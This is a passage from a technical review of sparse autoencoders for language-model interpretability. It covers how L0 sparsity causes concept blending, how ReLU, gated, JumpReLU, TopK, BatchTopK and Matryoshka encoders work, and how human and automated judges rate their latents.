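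However, a higher L0 does not clearly improve concept separation on every test. Targeted probe perturbation scores usually rise with L0, while spurious correlation removal scores have no clear trend, even though both tests switch off latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues call this difference confusing.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise between tests with different purposes and scales, and they warn against combining the scores into a single number. The range is therefore not an estimate of where latents are most interpretable. Someone who only wants latents that are easy to describe would choose a lower L0, and someone who wants to edit one fact at a time would probably choose a higher one.

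Gao and colleagues found a similar split on GPT-2 small. Simple text patterns explained latents best when *k* was low. But as *k* rose, the effects of switching off a latent were concentrated on fewer of the model's predictions, and the best latent for each known concept identified it more accurately, up to a point.

Both improvements had reversed by *k* = 512. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have only 768 numbers, so an SAE with 512 active latents is hardly sparse. It can reconstruct the vector well without finding much structure in it.

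### How a low L0 blends concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest why sparser SAEs do worse on some of these tests. They argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of concepts the model represents on a token. Below this value, an SAE can reduce its error by blending concepts that tend to occur together.

Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the activation and concept B adds (0, 1). The two appear together on 60% of tokens, each appears alone on 10%, and neither appears on the other 20%. The average token has 1.4 concepts, but the SAE can use only one latent per token.

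Suppose an SAE has one latent pointing along A and another along B, but only one can fire at a time. When both concepts are present, the SAE can reconstruct only one of them, for a squared error of 1. Tilting the A latent towards B, so that it points along (0.8, 0.6), and leaving the B latent unchanged reduces this error to 0.04, because the tilted latent fires at strength 1.4 and gives (1.12, 0.84), close to the target of (1, 1). But when only A is present, the tilted latent fires at strength 0.8 and gives (0.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), which raises the squared error from 0 to 0.36.

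| Concepts present | Share of tokens | Error with separate latents | Error with the tilted latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10% | 0 | 0.36 |
| B only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Tilting the latent cuts the average error by 90%, so training will favor it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when only one latent can fire and two perpendicular concepts sometimes occur together, a latent that blends the two concepts gives the lowest error.

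In this example, the tilted latent fires exactly when A is present. Someone who read the texts it fires on would correctly describe it as a latent for A, and it would get an excellent score for specificity. But its direction contains a lot of B, so strengthening it would change both concepts. The B latent also fires on only 10% of tokens, although B is present on 70%. Automated scores could therefore stay high while the latents become worse representations of the model's concepts. In a larger SAE, the tilted latent might also fire on some text with B alone, which would make the problem easier to detect.

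Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the idea on artificial activations built from known concepts. Their first experiment had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four, which weren't correlated with each other.

The SAE used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five concepts. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE started from the correct dictionary, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept. This blending did not occur when the concepts were uncorrelated.

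Negative correlations also caused blending, in which latents included a negative amount of a concept that tended to be absent when they fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". This could be a serious problem in real text, where many pairs of subjects rarely appear together.

In a larger experiment with 50 concepts and a correct L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 blended concepts in every latent. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. On a chart of fidelity against L0, the usual way to compare SAEs, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the blended one.

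### Too many active latents

An SAE whose L0 is too high can also blend concepts, but for a different reason. When enough latents can fire, many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the correct one.

Suppose the SAE in the two-concept example can now use two latents on every token. It can reach zero error with separate latents for A and B, or with latents pointing along (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The second pair represents A alone by firing at strengths of about 2.86 and 2.14, which makes their B components cancel. Both of these latents fire whenever either concept is present, so neither is a good detector for A or B. An L1 penalty would favor the separate latents, because they represent A with a total strength of 1 instead of 5, but TopK has no such penalty.

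In the 50-concept experiment, too high an L0 did less damage than too low an L0 and was easier to fix. With an L0 of 18, the SAE blended some concepts but still had many correct latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE ended up with the correct concepts, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. This suggests that anyone who changes L0 during training should start with it too high rather than too low.

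### Looking for the right L0

In a real language model, nobody knows the correct number of concepts per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of blending in the decoder instead. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, they calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between every pair of directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If concepts are perpendicular and each latent represents one of them, the similarity between any two latents is zero. Blending concepts makes latents overlap. For example, if two otherwise unrelated latents of length 1 both contain 0.3 of a third concept, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It is also 0.09 if both contain −0.3 of that concept, so the measure detects blending from negative correlations too. In the 50-concept experiment, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

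Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, another small open model. For both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, sparse probing, which builds classifiers from a small number of latents, also worked best at an L0 of around 200.

They advise training SAEs at several L0 values and checking other tests too, rather than using 200 for every SAE. The similarity curve for one layer of Gemma-2-2B was nearly flat over a wide range, so they think the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding an exact optimum. They still conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, since values below 100 are very common on Neuronpedia, even for large models.

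The evidence from artificial data is strong, but it's less clear how well it applies to language models. The artificial concepts are straight directions that add together, and some concepts in language models may not work this way. The tests on real SAEs cover two small models, a few layers and one dictionary width. Sparse probing gives only indirect evidence about random latents. In one of the Gemma experiments, each classifier used 16 latents, so it could score well even if the concept was spread over several of them. Neither the artificial data nor the probing shows that a randomly chosen latent is more interpretable at an L0 of 200 than at 50, and the SAEBench scores for descriptions suggest the opposite.

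The right L0 probably also depends on dictionary width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, because the SAE had room for only the more common concepts. This complicates comparisons between widths at equal L0. If an L0 of 80 is about right for a narrow dictionary, it may be too low for a wide one, whose latents would then blend concepts more because of the low L0 rather than the width itself.

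There may not be one right L0 for a whole dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, some BatchTopK latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more blended. BatchTopK applies the same cut-off to every latent, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this cut-off was too strict for some and too loose for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better on sparse probing at high L0.

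### One SAE for many levels of sparsity

Denser SAEs don't always have lower automated scores. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained a single SAE to work with any number of active latents from 1 to 128. For each token, they rank the latents by strength and reconstruct the activation from the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on. The loss is the average error of all these reconstructions:

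$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. An ordinary TopK SAE with a *k* of 128 can spread a concept over many latents, because only the final sum affects its loss. The new loss also requires the few strongest latents to give a good reconstruction on their own. A user can then choose L0 after training by deciding how many latents to keep.

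On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, this SAE had almost the same automated score at an L0 of 128 as at 32. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained at 128 than at 32. This SAE's fidelity matched or beat theirs across these levels. So at least part of the usual drop in scores seems to come from how dense SAEs are trained rather than from the number of active latents itself.

Balagansky and colleagues suggest that stronger activations may account for their SAE's good scores, but how often its latents fire could also contribute. They found that its latents tend to fire less often than those of ordinary SAEs. At an L0 of 128, the 65,536 latents must fire on an average of one token in 512 whatever the training method, so if most fire less often than in an ordinary SAE, a minority must fire more often. A test that draws every latent with equal probability will mostly draw the ones that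 fire less often.

### Overlap between languages

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether L0 changes which latents respond to the same meaning, using Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents were active on the last token. The main SAEs had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20.

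Karne measured overlap as the number of latents that two texts share, divided by the number active on at least one of them. If each text activates 20 latents and they share 11, the overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. The average overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

When Karne switched to SAEs with a larger L0, the sets of active latents became larger and noisier, but the same pattern appeared across languages, scripts, wordings and layers. So latents that respond to meaning in several languages don't seem to require a very low L0. This is only weak evidence about the share of interpretable latents, because the pattern could persist even if the extra active latents were hard to describe.

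Karne also found that descriptions of latents in the sparse SAEs could be misleading. Karne tested latents whose descriptions were about content, such as "musical instruments", and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In the deepest layer tested, these latents failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases but on 35% of Serbian versions in Cyrillic script. So latents in a very sparse SAE can still have poor sensitivity. Karne didn't repeat the test at a larger L0, so the results don't show whether denser SAEs would do better.

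### Rare latents may just be easier to label

Changing L0 at a fixed width also changes how often latents fire, which makes the effect of sparsity hard to isolate. The table shows the earlier calculation for a judge who always answers "no" on SAEBench's automated test, with the same assumptions but with 65,536 latents and different values of L0.

| L0 | Tokens on which the average latent fires | Random sequences with a firing | Score for always answering "no" |
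|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 71% |
| 80 | 0.12% | 2.5% | 70% |
| 160 | 0.24% | 5% | 68% |
| 320 | 0.49% | 10% | 64% |
| 640 | 0.98% | 19% | 58% |

The score for this strategy falls by only 3 points as L0 rises from 20 to 160, so the bias is small over most of the usual range. It falls by another 10 points from 160 to 640, so a drop in automated scores at very high L0 is weak evidence that the latents have become harder to understand.

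The bias can reverse in a narrow dictionary. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of 640, the average latent fires on 16% of tokens and in about 97% of the random sequences, so a judge who always answers "yes" would score 98% without reading the description.

Some of the advantage of rare latents is real, because latents that fire on a narrow range of inputs are often easier to describe. But this benefit comes from narrower firing, which a wider dictionary could provide without lowering L0.

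A study of a protein model shows how much firing frequency can matter when L0 stays the same. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an SAE with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active on each input. It was trained on Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures. They used the odd-one-out test with pieces of protein instead of text, and a language model as the judge.

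Their first experiment compared latents that reappear when training starts from different random weights with latents that don't. They matched the two groups on firing frequency and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching put both groups in a high-frequency band where, they write, "almost no latent is crisply interpretable". They then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and 17 of 141 (12%) passed with a pass mark of 50%. Both samples came from SAEs with the same *k*, so a difference in L0 can't explain why the rarer latents did better.

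They passed because the judge mostly checked whether a latent fired on the same amino acid, the building block of proteins, each time. A simple rule that looked only at the amino acids was right 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the judge, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. This kind of check favors rare latents, because no single amino acid is common enough for a latent that fires on a third of all positions to pass. A rare latent can pass even if the judge misses what makes it interesting, such as firing only where a protein binds zinc.

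The same could happen in language models if rare latents tend to fire on a single word. Comparing latents that fire equally often in SAEs with different L0, such as those active on 0.05% to 0.2% of tokens, would test this. If the latents from the sparser SAE still scored higher, rarity couldn't be the whole explanation. The comparison would need several frequency bands, since using only one could hide a real difference, as it did for Jedryszek and Crook.

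## How ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders work

A latent's output shows whether the latent fires and how strongly. A ReLU encoder controls both with a single bias. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders separate them, which lets an SAE remove weak activations without distorting strong ones.

Suppose one latent is meant to fire on legal contracts, and its encoder bias is zero. Its pre-activations on five tokens are −0.5, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4, and only the last two tokens are in contracts. The first three pre-activations aren't zero because the dictionary's directions overlap, so other concepts present on a token slightly raise or lower this latent's pre-activation.

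### ReLU with an L1 penalty

A ReLU turns each pre-activation $z$ into $f = \max(0, z)$, so the five outputs are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. The latent fires on both contract tokens and on two tokens unrelated to contracts.

The L1 penalty discourages these false positives, but it also weakens the true activations. Suppose no other latent is involved, the latent's direction has length 1, and $z$ is the amount of that direction actually present. The best output then minimises

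$$(z - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which gives $f = z - \lambda/2$, or zero if $z$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true activation of 1 comes out as 0.5, an example that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses to illustrate this effect, called *shrinkage*. The two contract tokens fall from 1.6 and 2.4 to 1.1 and 1.9. The false positive at 0.6 survives at a strength of 0.1, where it adds very little to the penalty.

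The same paper measures shrinkage in real SAEs with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{x} \cdot x\right]}$$

Squared error is lowest when every reconstruction is divided by $\gamma$, so a value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. At one site in Gemma-7B, $\gamma$ was 0.715 for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 11, and 0.895 for one with an L0 of 330. The sparser SAE had worse shrinkage because its penalty was stronger. For gated SAEs at the same site, $\gamma$ was between 0.99 and 1.04.

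### Why lowering the bias doesn't solve the problem

A ReLU SAE can remove more false positives by lowering the encoder bias. But as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, this makes the SAE underestimate the true activations. A bias of −1 subtracts 1 from every pre-activation, including those on contract tokens. Doubling the outputs corrects the average but exaggerates the differences between them:

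| Pre-activation with zero bias | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a contract? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU, bias 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| ReLU, bias −1, output doubled | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Threshold of 1, strength unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The newer encoders share the solution in the last row, which is to set a cut-off for firing without subtracting it from the activations that pass.

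*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes a toy case that makes the trade-off more precise. A concept is present half the time. When it is absent, the latent's pre-activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The paper doesn't calculate error rates, but they follow from the normal distribution:

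| Threshold | Fires when the concept is absent | Fails to fire when it is present | Share of firings with the concept present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.003% | 67% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 86% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes about two thirds of the false positives and misses only one true case in 44.

A ReLU with a bias of −1 can match these firing decisions, but its output is then too low by 1 on tokens that have the concept and pass the threshold, which gives a squared error of 1. Doubling the output reduces the average squared error to about 0.25. An encoder with a separate threshold can avoid the error entirely by passing these activations through unchanged.

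Real latents need a much clearer separation than this because most concepts are rare. If the concept were present on 1% of tokens instead of half, only 6% of firings at a threshold of 1 would be correct. If its pre-activations were also centred on 5 instead of 2, a threshold of 3 would raise this share to 88%. The paper presents the toy case as an untested aid to intuition, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers.

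### Gated encoders

A gated encoder calculates two pre-activations for each latent. The gate path decides whether the latent fires, and the magnitude path decides how strongly:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\left[w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \times \text{ReLU}\left(w_{\text{mag}} \cdot x + b_{\text{mag}}\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (The full version subtracts the decoder offset from $x$ first.)

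The gate and magnitude paths share their weights because two independent paths would double the size of the encoder. Each latent's magnitude weights are its gate weights multiplied by a positive number $\rho$, which the SAE learns along with the two biases. With shared weights, a gated encoder adds only two numbers per latent to an ordinary SAE. Shared weights also performed slightly better than separate weights in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, even though separate weights are more flexible.

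With shared weights, a gated encoder is a JumpReLU encoder. If $z$ is the magnitude path's pre-activation, the gate opens exactly when

$$z > \theta, \quad \text{where } \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$$

With $\rho = 1$, a magnitude bias of 0 and a gate bias of −1, the gate values in the contract example are −1.5, −0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4. The gate therefore opens on the last three tokens, and the outputs are 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 gives the same outputs.

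The two designs differ in training. The gate is a step from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in its weights usually changes nothing, and ordinary training gets no signal about how to improve it. The gated loss gets around this by treating the gate values as if they were activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \text{ReLU}(\pi) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert^2$$

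Here $\pi$ is the list of gate values before the step function is applied. The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values only, which encourages gates to close. The third penalizes the error of a reconstruction made from those positive values alone, which encourages gates to open when their latents are useful.

The gate values still shrink, but this does little harm because the magnitude path sets the strengths used in the SAE's output. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so the shrunken values don't affect the directions the SAE learns. Unfreezing the copy lowered performance.

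### JumpReLU encoders

A JumpReLU encoder learns the threshold directly:

$$f = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own $\theta$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on the number of active latents, instead of the sum of their strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

An activation of 0.1 now adds the same penalty as one of 10, so the SAE can't reduce the penalty by shrinking a latent that stays on. In the simple case with one latent, firing at strength $z$ removes $z^2$ of squared error and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only if $z > \sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best threshold is 1. This removes the false positive at 0.6 and leaves the activations on the contract tokens at their full strengths of 1.6 and 2.4. The L1 penalty with the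 same $\lambda$ weakened those activations and kept the false positive.

The difficulty is training the threshold. If it moves from 1 to 1.01, none of the five outputs in the example change, so neither does the loss. The calculated slope is zero, which wrongly suggests that the threshold doesn't matter. But over millions of tokens, a few will have pre-activations between 1 and 1.01, and the move will switch the latent off on those. The average loss therefore does change smoothly with the threshold:

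$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I \mid z = \theta\right] - \lambda\right) p(\theta)$$

$I$ is how much the reconstruction error rises if the latent switches off on a token right at the threshold. $\lambda$ is the penalty this removes, and $p(\theta)$ is how common such tokens are. Training raises the threshold if switching the latent off adds less error than the penalty it removes, and lowers the threshold if it adds more.

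A *straight-through estimator* is a way to estimate this slope during training. The SAE still uses the abrupt threshold to compute its output, but uses an artificial slope in place of the missing one when adjusting the weights. This artificial slope is zero except in a narrow window around the threshold, so only tokens whose values fall near the threshold affect the adjustment. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, while a window that is too wide includes tokens that aren't borderline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well after they rescaled the activations to a standard size.

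The penalty affects only the thresholds. All the other weights learn purely from reconstruction error, as they do in TopK.

JumpReLU takes more tuning than the other designs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, list three settings: $\lambda$, the width of the window and the starting threshold. For TopK, they list only $k$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a version that aims for a chosen L0, by replacing the penalty with

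$$\lambda \left(\frac{\lVert f \rVert_0}{L0_{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

With a target of 80, a token with 100 active latents and a token with 60 both have a penalty of $0.0625\lambda$, so this version discourages too few active latents as well as too many.

### TopK encoders

A TopK encoder has no penalty and no learned threshold. It ranks the pre-activations on each token, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is just the reconstruction error:

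$$f = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Without an L1 penalty, nothing causes shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping the same latents active on each token and recalculating their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The recalculated strengths were higher on average than the original ones for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

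Whether a TopK latent fires depends on the other latents. It has to beat the $k$-th largest pre-activation among them, and this changes from token to token. In the contract example, the outputs could look like this:

| In a contract? | Latent's pre-activation | $k$-th largest among other latents | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Yes | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
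| Yes | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0 |

The latent fires on a token outside a contract because fewer than $k$ other latents have higher pre-activations there. It fails to fire on the contract token where its own pre-activation is highest because at least $k$ others are higher still. These numbers are invented to show what can go wrong, and a well-trained SAE should make such mistakes less often, but a fixed $k$ makes them hard to avoid completely. If $k$ is 32, a token gets 32 active latents whether it involves five concepts or 50. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and would prefer to fix only the average number of active latents.

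### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

BatchTopK follows a suggestion by Gao and colleagues and keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, however they are distributed among the tokens. Suppose $k$ is 2, and the largest pre-activations are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2 on one token and 1.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on another. TopK keeps the two largest from each token, including the 0.6. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which replaces the 0.6 with the 2.2.

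BatchTopK makes a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch, which would be awkward when using the SAE to analyze a single text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore switches to a fixed threshold after training, set to the smallest positive activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

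In one SAE trained by Bussmann and colleagues, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Most tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability, but they expected it to be similar because the two designs are so alike.

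A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead of the rule for firing. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use BatchTopK to choose the active latents, then add up the reconstruction errors of the nested groups:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. In their main SAEs, the groups contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. (The full loss also includes the usual extra term for dead latents.)

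This is meant to prevent absorption. A latent for "short" outside the first 2,048 can't contribute to the smallest group's reconstruction, so the "starts with S" latent still has to fire on that word.

At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. A lower absorption rate doesn't mean that a Matryoshka SAE has found a definitive set of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

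### What the mechanisms predict

The main prediction is that removing weak activations makes a random firing easier to explain. In the toy case, 94% of firings with a strength between 0 and 1 are false positives. Without these weak firings, the concept is present in 86% of firings instead of 67%, so someone who sees a few random examples is more likely to notice what they have in common. A ReLU SAE has to keep its threshold low to avoid distorting strong activations, and the L1 penalty does little to discourage weak false positives. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that this is why many latents are clear at high strengths but noisy near zero.

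Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs should therefore do better than ReLU SAEs on tests that use a latent's full range of activations, but not on tests that use only the strongest ones. The advantage should remain at equal L0, because some of a ReLU SAE's active latents are weak false positives, and the other designs can instead activate latents for concepts that are present.

Some weak activations are meaningful, though. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other bridges, and a threshold that removed those firings would make the latent narrower and so easier to describe. A higher interpretability score would then come partly from a change in what the latent represents, rather than from less noise.

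Correcting shrinkage should have little effect on interpretability by itself. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by 1.4 doesn't change which texts it fires on, and the correlation used in simulation scores doesn't depend on scale. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers now use ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty mainly as a baseline, and comparisons with them partly reflect shrinkage. A newer encoder could therefore have much better fidelity than a ReLU SAE without having clearer latents.

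But shrinkage explains only part of the difference in fidelity between ReLU and gated SAEs. The researchers who developed gated SAEs froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. They also replaced both encoders with a search algorithm that chose active latents from each dictionary, and the gated dictionaries still had a small advantage. So gated SAEs seem to learn somewhat better directions, which could make their latents clearer. However, better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make latents easier to interpret, as the blended latents at low L0 show.

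It should be harder to predict from a latent's description when it fires in a TopK encoder than in a JumpReLU encoder. A JumpReLU latent fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold, but a TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the k largest for that token, which depends on the other latents. The problem should be worst on simple tokens, where TopK has to include weak activations to reach k. BatchTopK should reduce it by letting the number of active latents vary between tokens.

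JumpReLU and TopK may also produce more high-frequency latents than gated SAEs. An L1 penalty heavily penalizes a latent that fires strongly on a large share of tokens. An L0 penalty is the same for strong and weak firings, and under TopK each firing takes one of the $k$ places regardless of its strength. If latents that fire this often are hard to describe, JumpReLU and TopK could have clearer latents on average but a few very unclear ones that fire on many tokens.

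For Matryoshka SAEs, the clearest prediction is about sensitivity, since their general latents should have fewer gaps.

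## Ratings and scores across encoder designs

Human raters and language-model judges find the latents of gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable. Those of ReLU SAEs may be slightly less so. Most of the comparisons couldn't have detected a difference of a few percentage points, so they rule out a large advantage for any of the newer designs but not a small one.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026), the most recent comparison, is the only automated one in the table that reports a pass rate instead of an average score.

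| Study | Designs | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | Gated, ReLU | People | Gated slightly ahead, possibly by chance |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated, JumpReLU, TopK | People | Similar ratings |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated, JumpReLU, TopK | Gemini Flash | Small differences in the average |
| Lindsey and colleagues | ReLU and several newer designs | Claude 3 Haiku | Newer designs ahead of ReLU, but close to each other |
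| Karvonen and colleagues | Seven designs | GPT-4o-mini | Most newer designs hard to tell apart |
| Cao and colleagues | TopK, Matryoshka, Tree, Matching Pursuit | A language model | Matching Pursuit behind, the rest close |
| Naihin and Stambler | BatchTopK with two kinds of encoder | Claude Sonnet | Pass rates of 19% to 21% |

### Gated against ReLU

In the gated study, people blindly rated 171 matched pairs of latents, each with one gated and one ReLU latent. Of these pairs, 75 came from Pythia-2.8B and 96 from Gemma-7B. Raters judged whether each latent was interpretable, answering no (0), maybe (1) or yes (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. If gated latents were no more interpretable than ReLU latents, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about 6% of the time.

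The two models gave similar results, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is convincing alone. The researchers conclude that gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents, but they can't say whether gated latents are better.

The 0.13 gap is hard to convert into a difference in the share of interpretable latents. If the whole gap came from gating replacing ReLU's noes with yeses, the share of yeses would be 6.5 percentage points higher. If it came from maybes becoming yeses, the share would be 13 points higher, and if it came from noes becoming maybes, the share wouldn't change.

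The study was also too small to reliably detect a true difference of 0.13. Judging by the width of the interval, a standard two-sided test would need roughly 500 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The study may also understate the benefit of gating, because raters focused on each latent's strongest activations, while a gate should help mainly by removing weak false positives. Raters could still judge a ReLU latent interpretable if its strong activations had a clear meaning but its activations near zero were noisy.

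Because of a bug, people rated the latents from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the model these came from. This lapse in the blinding probably did little harm, because they still didn't know which encoder had produced each latent.

### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked people whether latents from 131,000-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 9B were interpretable. The proportions of yes, maybe and no answers were similar for all three designs. Each rater judged latents from every SAE, so a strict rater lowered the results for all designs equally.

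With 135 ratings per design, the study could miss a difference of about 11 points. It provides even weaker evidence on whether one design handles a high L0 better than another, because each design had only 45 ratings at each of the three target sparsity levels. At each level, the margin of error for the difference between two designs is about 19 points.

Raters in this study saw examples from each latent's full activation range, which would have made it a better test of the effect of weak activations if it had included ReLU SAEs. All three designs it did include have a way of removing weak activations. The other human study included ReLU SAEs but emphasised strong activations, so neither study really tests the main prediction about encoders.

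Gao and colleagues expected randomly sampled activations to be clearer in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs, but many in their GPT-4 SAEs were still unclear. TopK could still have improved clarity without solving most of the problem.

The automated half of the JumpReLU study was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlation between Gemini's predictions and the real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, and slightly higher again for TopK. All three designs scored much higher than an untrained SAE. Scores varied far more within each design than between designs.

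Sampling error can't explain even a small gap between the designs' average scores. Each design has about 51,000 latents, so if scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each average is only about 0.001. But something other than the encoder could still cause the gap.

The averages pool SAEs with very different L0 values, and the 154 SAEs can't be split equally among the three designs. Suppose two designs have identical scores at every L0, and the score falls by 0.05 each time L0 doubles. If one design's SAEs have 50% higher L0, its average will be about 0.03 lower. Pooling could therefore create or hide a difference of this size between designs.

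Testing the explanations on the texts Gemini had used to write them probably raised the scores of all three designs, though not necessarily by the same amount.

An SAE's position in the model also seems to matter. Scores were lowest for SAEs on layer 20 and for those on attention outputs. A fair comparison therefore needs the same mix of positions as well as L0 values.

### How evenly the active latents share the work

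A person who wants to explain one of the model's predictions would prefer most of the active latents to be irrelevant to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated how much each active latent affects the model's score for the correct next token, and converted the sizes of these effects into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. They then calculated

$$r = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)}{\text{number of active latents}}$$

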